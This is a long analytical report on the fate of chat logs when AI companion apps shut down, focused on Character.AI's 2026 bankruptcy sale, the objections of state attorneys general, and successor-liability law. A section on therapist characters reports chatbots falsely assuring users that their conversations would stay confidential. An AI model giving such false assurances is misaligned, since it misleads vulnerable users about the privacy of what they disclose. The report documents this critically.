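| Character.AI | Single messages, then the account | No deleted messages |

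The apps failed to delete conversations for different reasons. Replika wiped its main database from the phone, but it had also written the conversations into files for diagnosing crashes. Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI removed messages from their main databases but left them in the write-ahead logs, files where a database records changes before making them permanent. Linky.AI never removed the old conversation and offered no way to delete an account from within the app.

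Kindroid and Character.AI, which keep their main logs on company servers, did better. Before deletion, the researchers could find login tokens on the phone and use them to download a user's history from either company. After they deleted the Kindroid account, its tokens stopped working.

The difference partly reflects what the researchers could inspect. They had full access to the phone but none to the companies' servers, backups or internal records. Kindroid and Character.AI passed a test of whether an outsider could still retrieve the messages, which doesn't prove that the companies had erased them. The team also used small sets of test messages and tested only the Android apps, so other versions may behave differently.

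These leftover files matter more once a company has closed, because shutting down its servers doesn't delete them from users' phones and nobody remains to fix the app. Reading the files takes technical skill and deep access to the phone, so they pose a greater risk in a police investigation or a bitter divorce than when someone casually looks through the phone. To test their tool on incriminating material, the researchers asked each chatbot whether to rob a convenience store, then told it the robbery had succeeded. The tool recovered chats from all six apps.

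### Why nobody checks, and what a regulator could do

A judge made Toysmart confirm in an affidavit that it had destroyed its customer list. A company that closes outside court normally has no such duty. Its users can't inspect its servers, and the employees who knew where the backups were have left. Embodied told customers in advance that it would have no staff to answer questions. A company may overlook a copy even if it tries to delete everything. If it lies about deleting the data, it is unlikely to be caught unless a former employee talks or the data turns up for sale, perhaps as training material for an AI developer.

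Private certifiers could fill part of this gap. Embodied stated in its privacy policy that Moxie was certified under PRIVO's children's privacy programme. In 2000, a similar body, TRUSTe, alerted the government when Toysmart offered its customer list for sale. A failure to delete data is harder for a certifier to notice, because it leaves no public sign like Toysmart's advertisement. Embodied's closing notice gave PRIVO no role in checking the deletion.

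A dissolved corporation can still be sued for at least three years under Delaware law, which governs many American startups. If it promised to delete its logs and kept them, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC can also demand documents from companies it isn't accusing of anything, so it could ask a cloud provider whether the old storage account still exists and who pays for it.

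Fines are a weaker threat, because a dissolved company may have no money left and the FTC generally can't fine a first offender under section 5. An order to destroy the data would help former users more than a fine would. The FTC can also sometimes hold individual executives responsible for a deception they took part in or had the power to stop. If the logs have gone to a buyer, the buyer is usually the better target, since it has the data and probably more money. Bavaria's regulator fined both the seller and the buyer of an online shop for this kind of data transfer.

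Regulators would have more influence before the closure. While the sales of RadioShack and 23andMe were pending, the FTC wrote about its concerns to the ombudsman in the first case and the US Trustee's office in the second. A closure outside court involves neither office, but the FTC could write directly to the company when a companion app announces its last day. It could ask for the deletion date, a list of suppliers that hold copies, and the name of someone who will confirm in writing that the deletion is finished. If the company gave a week's notice, as Soulmate did, the FTC would have to act very quickly.

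Californians have another option if a closed company's logs reach data brokers. Since January 2026, they have been able to send a single deletion request to more than 500 registered brokers, which were due to start processing requests in late summer, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *January 2026* (2025). The request goes only to registered brokers, so it would not reach a founder who kept the database on an old laptop or an AI developer that bought it privately and never registered.

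## The Character.AI bankruptcy and the dispute over its users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy and needs a judge's approval to sell its main assets, so its case is producing a detailed public record of what happens to its users' chat logs. Companies that close outside court rarely leave such a record. The judge, Brendan Shannon of Delaware, approved the sale of RadioShack's customer data in 2015. By 6 December 2026, Character Technologies had chosen a buyer for its app and its adult users' chats, but Shannon had not yet ruled on the sale.

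| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Google licenses the company's technology and hires its founders |
| 1 July 2026 | Character.AI revises its privacy policy |
| 12 October | The company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy |
| 14 October | 40 attorneys general raise privacy and safety concerns |
| 27 October | The US Trustee asks for a consumer privacy ombudsman |
| 30 October | Shannon reportedly encourages an appointment without requiring one |
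| 4 November | Shannon approves the rules for the auction |
| 14 November | The company picks Smirks and Pangs as first bidder for the app |
| By 18 November | Shannon orders an ombudsman and the US Trustee selects one |
| 20–23 November | 42 attorneys general object to the sale |
| By 27 November | The company names the investor behind Smirks and Pangs |
| 2 December | The company announces that Smirks and Pangs has won the auction |
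| 7 and 8 December | Scheduled hearing on the sale |

### Why the company failed

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users design characters and publish them for other people to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's language model technology and hired its co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using the technology and license it to others. Google stressed that it had "no ownership stake" and that Character.AI remained a separate company, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. Character.AI therefore kept its users and their chats.

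Character.AI also faced a growing number of lawsuits. In 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued over his suicide, which followed a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. At least seven families have sued over suicides or other harm, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the company settled several of the cases early in 2026.

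Character.AI's legal trouble continued after it settled with families. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). By October, 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

That last figure comes from Colin Adams, the chief executive, who explained the bankruptcy to the court in a sworn declaration. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that he blamed high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable, and potential investors' worries about the litigation. These problems made each other worse, since a company that loses money needs new investors to pay its lawyers. But Adams was describing the failure of a company he ran, and citing legal costs doesn't explain why so many people had reason to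 sue.

The app may also have been shrinking. In a complaint filed on 8 January, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said it had over 20 million monthly users. By October it had about 12 million users worldwide, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. If the two figures are comparable, the app lost at least 40% of its users in nine months. Part of the loss may be due to a safety measure the company took in 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

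### Disney's offer for the technology

In 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over unauthorised use of its characters. A year later Disney became the stalking horse bidder, offering $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. Dupré reported that Disney also plans to hire most of the workforce.

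Disney's offer does not include the chats. Google made a similar deal two years earlier and, as far as is known, did not acquire the conversations either. A Disney subsidiary had previously paid to have Toysmart's customer list destroyed.

But the company wanted to sell much more than Disney was buying. It told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of "all or substantially all" of its assets. No bidder for the app appeared publicly in the first month of the case, so the states and the US Trustee began arguing about a sale of the chats before there was a known buyer.

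### What the therapist characters promised

Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, had tested Character.AI chatbots that posed as therapists. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that one chatbot wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", and added that this was a promise. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia submitted the chatbots' replies to the court two days after the bankruptcy began. In the same filing, they asked that any buyer honour users' opt-outs, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

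The US Trustee then quoted the chatbots' replies, including one in which a chatbot called itself a "safe, confidential space" and wrote, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

A few replies can't show how often users received such assurances, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) points out that the replies also aren't part of the company's privacy policy. Judge Walsh, who handled the 23andMe case, held that the Bankruptcy Code's special limit on selling customer data depends only on the formal policy in force on the day a company files for bankruptcy. On his reading, a chatbot's promise would not entitle anyone to an ombudsman.

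The promises are more useful to a regulator who accuses the company of deception, because the test is whether a reasonable consumer would be misled about something important. Character.AI could answer that its characters are fictional and that no sensible adult would treat their words as company policy. This defence is weaker when a user asks a chatbot playing a therapist, rather than a pirate, whether it will keep her secrets. The company built the product that gave her a wrong answer about something a person in distress would care about a great deal.

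The Consumer Federation of America made the same point to the judge in November. It warned that advertising-technology companies and data brokers could exploit the therapist chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026).

### The US Trustee's objection

On 27 October the US Trustee objected that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without an ombudsman. The office was especially concerned about minors' data, health information and anything else "users would reasonably expect to be private".

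The Bankruptcy Code requires an ombudsman only if the company's policy prohibits the transfer. The policy in force when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy has a business-transfer clause, under which the company "may disclose certain information" during the negotiation or closing of a merger, asset sale, financing or acquisition.

The US Trustee called this language "ambiguous" because it allows the company to disclose personal information but does not mention transferring or selling it. This argument is fairly weak on its own, because the clause covers disclosure to another company at the closing of an asset sale, which is hard to read as anything other than handing over the data. Unlike 23andMe's clause, this one also doesn't mention bankruptcy, but a bankruptcy sale is still a sale of company assets. Walsh thought adding the word had made no real difference to 23andMe's policy.

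The phrase "certain information" is more of a problem for the company because it leaves unclear whether users' conversations are included. As the Illinois Attorney General noted, the policy also told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", yet the winning bid for the app includes millions of dollars in cash. The wording probably comes from privacy laws such as California's, which don't count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale. A lawyer might therefore read the promise as allowing the transfer, but an ordinary user would not.

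#### The revision of 1 July

Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, a little over three months before it filed for bankruptcy. The US Trustee pointed out that the company was apparently already trying to sell its assets at the time. The office asked the company to produce a record of earlier versions that would establish:

- whether they had disclosed that personal information might change hands in a sale or reorganisation;
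- how the company had told users about changes;
- whether it had given them enough notice.

The office evidently did not know whether the July revision had added or widened the business-transfer clause, and the date alone doesn't prove it did. On Walsh's reading, the company might still avoid a mandatory ombudsman if the clause was new. But applying the clause to older chats without users' consent would conflict with the FTC's position since the Gateway Learning case. Most of the chats for sale presumably date from before July.

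#### The company's reply

Character.AI replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the sale, but that it was willing to consent to one "under appropriate circumstances". 23andMe had taken nearly the same position the year before, but dropped it the day before its hearing.

Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the policy reserves a right to disclose user data in a sale, but told Smalley that this should not be enough because people agree to a privacy policy "long before anyone contemplates a sale". She thought users should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. Her criticism applies to the law as much as to the company, since the Bankruptcy Code gives most weight to the privacy policy, which few users read.

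### How the ombudsman was appointed

At a hearing on 30 October, Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to the news service MLex, as summarised in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. Five days later he approved the bidding rules for the auction.

Shannon had ordered an appointment by 18 November. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from the Oregon Department of Justice, announced the order that day and named the US Trustee's choice as Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert. Other states made similar announcements over the next two weeks. Oregon's attorney general claimed to have "secured" the appointment, but the US Trustee had also asked for it and the company had said it might agree. It is unclear whether the company consented or Shannon overruled it.

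The ombudsman's task is broader than the statute requires. According to the Oregon release, her review covers the company's AI assets, the running of the platform, and users' accounts, chats and other sensitive details. Because the order expressly covers chats, she doesn't first have to decide whether they meet the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information. She is also expected to recommend safeguards, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

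Her main difficulty is a lack of time. If the US Trustee chose her shortly before 18 November, she had about three weeks before the sale hearing. Elise Frejka had two months to study RadioShack's simpler records, and Neil Richards spent more than a month on 23andMe. The company announced the winning bid only five days before the hearing, so she has had little time to examine the final deal.

North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, announced on 30 November that the ombudsman would file reports before the company could sell any assets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Apparently no report had become public by 6 December.

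### The objection of 42 attorneys general

By late November, the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, led by both Republicans and Democrats. Its lawyers filed a full objection to the sale, on 20 November according to Jones, or on Monday 23 November according to the Illinois Attorney General's press release.

The coalition's figures of more than 21 million US accounts and over 2.1 million registered to minors may overstate the number of people, since some may have several accounts. The count of minors' accounts is probably too low, because it relies on the age people gave when they joined, and a 14-year-old who wanted to use the app had an obvious reason to claim to be older.

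Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes the coalition's main legal claim that "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information", particularly sensitive chats and those that users "created when they were minors". Some of the states' own privacy laws don't support such a broad claim. California and Washington limit the sale of data but conditionally exempt transfers in a bankruptcy. The states have better arguments under their general laws against deception, given what the policy told users about selling data, and a strong one under the federal rules on children under 13, which have no exception for mergers.

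The attorneys general also alleged that the company had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users. If so, bidders could set their price knowing more about what the chats contained than the judge who had to decide whether to allow their sale. The company's standard sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

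Jackson asked the court to block the sale of children's data "while we work through the legal steps necessary to protect this data". Jones also called for a pause, partly because the company may have had no legal right to collect some of the data or to build its models from it. He conceded that the assets lose value over time, which is the main argument for a quick sale. A bankrupt company still has to pay for its app's servers, and users may leave before a sale is completed.

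But delay would not necessarily harm users. If no sale goes through and the app closes, Shannon could still order the company to destroy the chats, as the judge in the XY Magazine case did with its readers' profiles. People who want to keep talking to their characters would lose them, but they could be given time to export their conversations first.

### Who is behind Smirks and Pangs

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated in Delaware the day before, as the first bidder for the app and its user data. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. If Character.AI sold to another bidder, Smirks and Pangs would receive a $350,000 "break-up fee", a payment that compensates a first bidder for its effort.

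On 19 November the company asked Shannon to let it keep the name of the bidder's financial sponsor secret. It argued that the name was "commercially sensitive" and that disclosing it could reveal the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI.

The states asked the court to reject the bidder and its fee. Shannon approved the opening bid the following week, on condition that the bidder reveal who was behind it. The bidder named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) adds that one of the firm's venture funds, Octave Fund I, owns Smirks and Pangs outright. Some later reports still called the bidder anonymous, although it had identified its backer by 27 November.

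Knowing Octave's name helps users only a little. Regulators now know which firm to question, and a user could look it up before deciding whether to delete her account. But Octave is a fund manager, and users still don't know whose money it invests. The name also doesn't show whether the buyer already ran a similar business, which the FTC asked about in the Toysmart case. Smirks and Pangs was three weeks old at the auction and had no record of running any business.

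### The auction

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes the brand, the website and apps, and the AI models. Disney won its licence for $20 million, so the two deals are worth more than $52 million. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder and can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs doesn't complete the purchase.

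The $32 million winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The rest was not cash, so comparing the full bid with the $10 million opening offer overstates the increase. The cash alone was still about two and a half times the opening offer, which suggests that at least one other bidder wanted the platform.

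The cash comes to about $1.30 for each US account not registered to a minor, far less than TTAM paid per customer for 23andMe. Neither price was for the data alone. Smirks and Pangs is also buying the models, the brand and accounts outside the United States, and the company's announcement gives no separate price for the chats.

### "Not a sale of user data to a data buyer"

In the same announcement, the company rejected "some public reports" about the deal. It argued that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running. The company said user information would transfer with the platform so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories.

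The distinction is reasonable, and the FTC drew a similar one in 2000 when it agreed to let Toysmart sell its customer list only together with the whole website. A user who has talked to the same character every evening for two years probably wants the new owner to have her chats, and would be angrier if the character could no longer draw on them.

But the argument fits active users much better than former ones. The app has more than 21 million US accounts but only about 12 million monthly users worldwide. At least 9 million US accounts, or over 40%, must have been inactive in a typical month, and probably more. The company doesn't need to transfer those users' chats for them to continue "without interruption". David Vladeck of the FTC made a related point about XY Magazine's former readers, who no longer expected to hear from it. The company could leave dormant accounts out of the sale,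 or withhold them until their owners log in again.

It is also unclear who will run the platform. Walsh approved the sale of 23andMe partly because the buyer would keep the same staff. Disney plans to hire most of Character.AI's workforce, so Smirks and Pangs may have to find new people, who would have access to the conversations. In its announcement, the company described the buyer as "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards, but the states complained that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to maintain them.

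#### The accounts of minors

The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. As late as 30 November, Hong reported that minors' chats were part of the sale, and the coalition had asked the court to exclude them. If the company keeps its promise, more than 2 million US accounts will not go to the buyer.

The promise covers only accounts that currently belong to minors. Someone who joined at 15 in 2023 and truthfully gave her age is now an adult, and her account could go to the buyer with everything she wrote at 15. The coalition's filing covered chats that people created when they were minors, which includes hers. The US Trustee had also noted that the app's users "include or previously included minors". The company could identify and exclude these chats by comparing each message's date with the user's date of birth, which it collects.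 Chats by children who lied about their age would be much harder to find.

The announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the chats the company keeps. They would stay with a bankrupt company that has sold its app and lost most of its staff. Unless the court orders their deletion, somebody could try to sell them later. The limits on what minors can do in the app are voluntary, so a new owner could lift them and start collecting children's conversations again, as Alaska's acting attorney general warned.

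### The hearing on 7 and 8 December

Character.AI can't complete either deal without Shannon's approval, although some headlines described it as already sold. As of 6 December, he was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close both deals around 31 December.

Shannon could approve the sale, refuse it, postpone it or attach conditions. In the RadioShack case, the states settled with the company before he had to decide whether selling data despite a clear promise not to would break consumer-protection law. The states did not press that argument at the 23andMe hearing. If the 42 attorneys general press it against Character.AI and don't settle first, Shannon may have to rule on it.

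## What the buyer of Character.AI would owe its users

If Judge Shannon approves the sale, Smirks and Pangs will hold the chats of millions of people who have only ever dealt with Character.AI. Under the contract it signed on 16 November 2026, it would not take over Character.AI's privacy promises, but it would still have to obey the privacy laws that apply to any company holding such data. Shannon could add duties in the order approving the sale, though the contract contains terms meant to prevent this.

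### The seller's assurances

On 5 November, Character.AI filed a standard contract for bidders on the app. It transferred the assets "as is" and had no terms on how a buyer should handle users' conversations. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed 11 days later does address privacy. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it adds representations, which are statements of fact that the seller vouches for, about users' consent, age checks, minors and the company's dealings with state attorneys general.

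These representations expire at closing, the day the buyer takes over. A false statement might give Smirks and Pangs a reason to withdraw before then, but it can't claim compensation from Character.AI afterwards. Such terms are common in bankruptcy sales because the seller pays the money to its creditors and soon has nothing left to sue for.

Users could never have enforced these statements, since Character.AI made them only to the buyer. The expiry still matters to users because a buyer that could get money back for missing consents would have a reason to look for them after the purchase. Smirks and Pangs has a reason to check before closing but much less reason afterward, when finding a missing consent would only create a problem for the buyer.

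The company may have the records for such a check. According to state filings described by Jones, it told the buyer that it could largely identify which consents and policies applied to the data used to train each model. If it has similar records for stored chats, a new owner could apply the 2023 policy to a conversation from 2023, though the signed contract doesn't require this.

### What the sale order must contain

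Most of the terms that affect users are conditions on the sale order. Smirks and Pangs agreed to buy the business only if Shannon approves the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". This condition would rule out the kind of consent the ombudsman recommended for 23andMe, as well as the compromise of leaving dormant users' chats behind until they log in and accept the new owner.

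Shannon would also have to find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closed. This is presumably meant mainly to protect the buyer from lawsuits like those brought by the families of teenagers who died. A family with such a claim would have to seek money from the bankrupt company instead. The same words would probably also protect the buyer from claims over earlier privacy violations, for example if Character.AI had wrongly shown someone's chats to an advertiser in 2025.

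The outcome is less clear if the buyer misuses an old chat. Suppose that next spring Smirks and Pangs publishes a conversation from 2024. The conversation took place before closing, but the buyer would be publishing it afterward. A court should treat the publication as the buyer's own act, because otherwise the buyer could do anything it liked with the old chats. Still, the buyer could use the wording to argue that it is protected. Shannon could remove that argument by adding a sentence that limits the protection to what Character.AI did.

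The last and broadest condition is that the order must not impose duties the buyer hasn't accepted. The buyer may therefore refuse to close if the order includes a privacy term that the states or the ombudsman want but the buyer hasn't agreed to.

That threat is weaker than the one Judge Walsh faced in the 23andMe case. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, offered $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration, according to Faisal, against $24.7 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs. If Smirks and Pangs left over a strict privacy condition and Immersive accepted it, creditors would lose about $2.2 million in cash. Immersive may want the same protections, but because Shannon has a second buyer at nearly the same price, he can risk testing how firmly the first will hold to its conditions.

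### What changed after the auction

The company announced one clear change on 2 December. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer "under the terms of the transaction". The signed contract covered minors only through the seller's assurance, so the company must have agreed new terms or be planning to put the exclusion in the sale order.

The announcement did not mention the conditions on consent, past liability or new duties. Those conditions may also have changed, since parties often rewrite a sale order between the auction and the hearing. Publishers Clearing House, whose 2025 bankruptcy also had an ombudsman, filed a revised order ten days after its auction, with comments from the winning bidder and others, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. Character.AI's hearing is only five days after the announcement.

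The company's assurance that the buyer is "committed to maintaining" its standards is much vaguer than a contract term. But if Smirks and Pangs approved the statement and then abandoned those standards, the FTC or a state could argue that it had misled users who stayed because of the assurance.

### What the states asked for

On 14 October, two days into the bankruptcy, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked that anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data meet nine conditions. The conditions had no legal force, because the states made them in a notice reserving their right to object later. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the states wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks, privacy and chatbots that pose as doctors. They also wanted a buyer to honour users' opt-outs.

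In November, the larger coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. It also wanted any buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises and face limits on reselling sensitive conversations, The News International reported. The table compares these demands with the contract and the later announcement.

| What the states want | Contract signed on 16 November | Announcement of 2 December |
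|---|---|---|
| The buyer follows the old privacy policy | No duty | A general commitment to existing privacy standards |
| The buyer honours opt-outs and deletion requests | No duty | Not mentioned |
| Children's chats stay out of the sale | Only a seller's assurance about minors | Accounts of current minors excluded |
| The app checks users' ages | Only a seller's assurance, which lapses | A general commitment to existing safety standards |
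| The buyer can't freely resell the data | No limit | Not mentioned |

The states got most of what they wanted on current minors but, as far as the public statements show, very little for adults.

### Selling the chats again

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, objected in a press release that there was "nothing to stop the buyer from doing whatever it wants" with the chats, including selling them again (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The Illinois Attorney General warned that an affiliate or a later owner could also receive the chats without notice to users, regulators or Shannon.

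The contract allowed the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to have foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. These terms make the buyer hard for outsiders to assess, so a written limit on reselling the data is more important, though neither term proves that the buyer plans to resell it.

Character.AI reported losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has $24.7 million in cash, enough to cover about three months of those losses. Smirks and Pangs won't inherit most of the legal bills, and it may run the app more cheaply. If it can't, it will soon need money, and the chats will be among the few things it can sell. It could also use them for advertising. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* that the assets include Character.AI's accounts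 with advertising networks.

California's and Washington's limits on selling data would restrict some resales even if the contract doesn't, but neither state's limits would apply if another company bought the whole business. If Smirks and Pangs went bankrupt in 2028, its users could face the same dispute again, and their data could pass to a third owner. The buyer of 23andMe accepted limits on this kind of later sale.

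### How a buyer takes property free of old claims

Outside bankruptcy, a company that buys another's assets doesn't normally take on its debts. Most states recognise four exceptions:

- the buyer agrees to take them on;
- the deal amounts to a merger in all but name;
- the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller;
- the parties arranged the sale to defraud creditors.

These exceptions can make a buyer responsible for the seller's broken contracts as well as for injuries, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*. In an ordinary sale, someone with a claim against Character.AI might try the "mere continuation" exception because Smirks and Pangs plans to run the same app under the same name for the same users, though many courts also require the two companies to have the same owners.

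Bankruptcy lets the buyer avoid that argument. Under section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code, a company can sell property free and clear of any "interest in such property" that someone else holds, provided that at least one of five conditions applies:

1. other law allows a sale free of the interest;
2. the holder consents;
3. the interest is a lien, such as a mortgage, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens on the property;
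4. the interest is in genuine dispute;
5. a court could make the holder accept money instead.

The Code doesn't define "interest in property." The phrase clearly covers a mortgage, but it may not cover a user's right to have a company keep its promise.

#### Trans World Airlines

The leading case for Delaware is *In re Trans World Airlines*, a 2003 decision by the Third Circuit appeals court, which Shannon has to follow. TWA went bankrupt in 2001 and sold its business to American Airlines. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was pursuing discrimination claims by some of TWA's employees, and a group of flight attendants held travel vouchers from TWA's settlement of a sex-discrimination lawsuit. The EEOC and the flight attendants argued that American had to honour these rights because they were not interests in TWA's planes or routes.

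The court disagreed. It held that the claims were interests in property because they arose from the assets being sold, reasoning that TWA would not have employed these people without an airline to run. It also found that money could satisfy both the discrimination claims and the vouchers, so the fifth condition applied. If the claims had survived the sale, the court reasoned, the employees could have recovered in full from American while TWA's other unsecured creditors received only a share of what was left.

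Smirks and Pangs can draw support from this decision. A promise about chats is more closely connected to the chats than a flight attendant's voucher is to an aeroplane, so if the voucher was an interest in property, a user's contractual right to privacy may well be one too. The case also weakens the rule in *Golden State*, under which a buyer can inherit an order against the seller. Courts had extended that rule to discrimination claims, yet American took TWA's business free of such claims.

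#### Where the decision may not reach

A privacy promise doesn't fit the fifth condition well. A flight attendant can accept the price of a free ticket in place of the ticket, but money can't keep a stranger from reading about a user's suicide attempt. The users' lawyers could argue that no court would force a user to accept money instead, at least while her chats remain unread.

Character.AI would then need to meet another condition. It could argue that the alleged right is in genuine dispute, which is certainly true. It could also argue that users consented, because some courts treat silence after proper notice as consent. That would be harsh for users who never understood that a bankruptcy notice called for a response.

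Inadequate notice could also leave the buyer open to users' claims. In 2016, the Second Circuit appeals court in New York refused to apply the free-and-clear order from the General Motors bankruptcy to owners of cars with a dangerous ignition defect. The old company knew, or should have known, about the defect but had not told the owners directly that the sale would affect their claims. The court held that this denied them due process, their constitutional right to be heard. The decision doesn't bind courts in Delaware, but Shannon may find it persuasive. Character.AI reproduced the sale notice on its blog in the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. A former user who last opened the app in 2024 was unlikely to find it there, and the company has email addresses for many such people.

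### Laws that still apply after the sale

A free-and-clear order deals with claims against the old owner, but it doesn't allow the new owner to break the law. An airline that buys a bankrupt rival's planes, for example, can avoid the rival's old debts, but it must still follow safety rules when it flies them.

The buyer's liability over chat logs would begin roughly at the closing date. Suppose Character.AI illegally collected a child's messages in 2024. A state that tried to make the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, pay a penalty for this would probably fail, as the EEOC did, even though both are government bodies. If Smirks and Pangs then used the same messages for advertising in 2027, the state could sue it for its own conduct. Government lawyers often ask for a sentence in the sale order confirming that regulators keep this power, and the 42 attorneys general would probably ask for one too.

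Character.AI itself also has to obey state law while it is bankrupt. Under 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), a bankrupt company that keeps running its business must manage its property according to the laws of the state where the property is. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to a company that is selling its business rather than running it. Judge Walsh's ruling on 23andMe gives the states a more direct argument, because he held that state privacy laws can restrict the sale of customer data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that bankruptcy "should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

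This approach protects users only where a law exists. An order can't cancel California's deletion right, but where a state has no privacy statute, it can leave users with only the old company's promise.

### The exception for consumer loans

Congress has protected one group of consumers from free-and-clear sales. Under section 363(o) of the Bankruptcy Code, anyone who buys consumer loans from a bankrupt lender remains subject to the borrowers' related claims and defences. Suppose a man borrows through a dealer to buy a car that turns out to have a fake mileage reading. If the law lets him refuse to pay the original lender because of the fraud, he can usually also refuse to pay someone who buys the loan in the lender's bankruptcy.

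Congress added this rule in 2005, in the same Act that created the consumer privacy ombudsman. It evidently knew how to make a consumer's rights survive a bankruptcy sale, because it did so for borrowers. For privacy, it provided for an adviser and a hearing before the sale, but set no rule about what the buyer owes afterwards. A lawyer for Smirks and Pangs would argue that courts shouldn't add a protection that Congress left out.

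Copying section 363(o) for privacy would help users less than the section helps borrowers. The section puts a bankruptcy buyer in the same position as a buyer in an ordinary sale. This helps borrowers because ordinary law already lets many of them raise their complaints against whoever owns the debt. But someone who buys a database outside bankruptcy often takes on none of the seller's promises. To protect chat logs, Congress would have to require the buyer to follow the privacy policy under which the company collected them.

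### Is the buyer bound by the old policy?

The law firm Finnegan advises companies that a sale of personal data must be consistent with the seller's existing privacy policy, which will still apply to the data afterwards. Buyers who can't uphold the policy may have to forgo the purchase. This advice matches the position the FTC has taken since the Gateway Learning case.

However, the FTC has mostly applied that position to companies that changed their own promises, and Smirks and Pangs has not promised Character.AI's users anything in a privacy policy of its own. 23andMe's customers had a better argument because, under their transfer clause, the privacy policy would still apply after a sale. Character.AI's clause, as ConductAtlas recorded it, has no such term.

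That record dates from May 2026, so the clause was there before the July revision that worried the US Trustee. This helps Character.AI defend the transfer, since it did not add the clause just before going bankrupt, but it doesn't help the buyer justify new uses of the chats.

The attorneys general, however, argue that the proposed terms bind the buyer to nothing. This seems right as a description of the contract, since the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. But they also argue that the buyer would still have duties under federal and state privacy laws.

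Smirks and Pangs may bind itself to the existing privacy policy by accident. If it keeps the app running on 1 January with that policy still on the website, the policy becomes its own statement to users. Breaking it would be ordinary deception, and the FTC would not need to argue that a buyer inherits the seller's promises. If the buyer posts a weaker policy on the first day and applies it to old chats, the FTC could call the change unfair. That case would be harder to win, because the buyer would reply that it never made the earlier promise and that a court had approved its purchase free and clear.

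### A deletion request one month later

Suppose the sale closes on 31 December 2026 with the November terms unchanged for adults. Nora, an invented user in her thirties, spent most of 2024 telling a therapist character about her panic attacks and her drinking. She has not opened the app since. On 31 January 2027, she asks Smirks and Pangs to delete everything.

Nora's deletion request may well succeed whatever the law requires, because Character.AI already lets people delete their accounts and a new owner would gain little by keeping one unhappy former user's chats. Her legal position matters if the company ignores her, keeps a copy, or has decided that old therapy chats are valuable.

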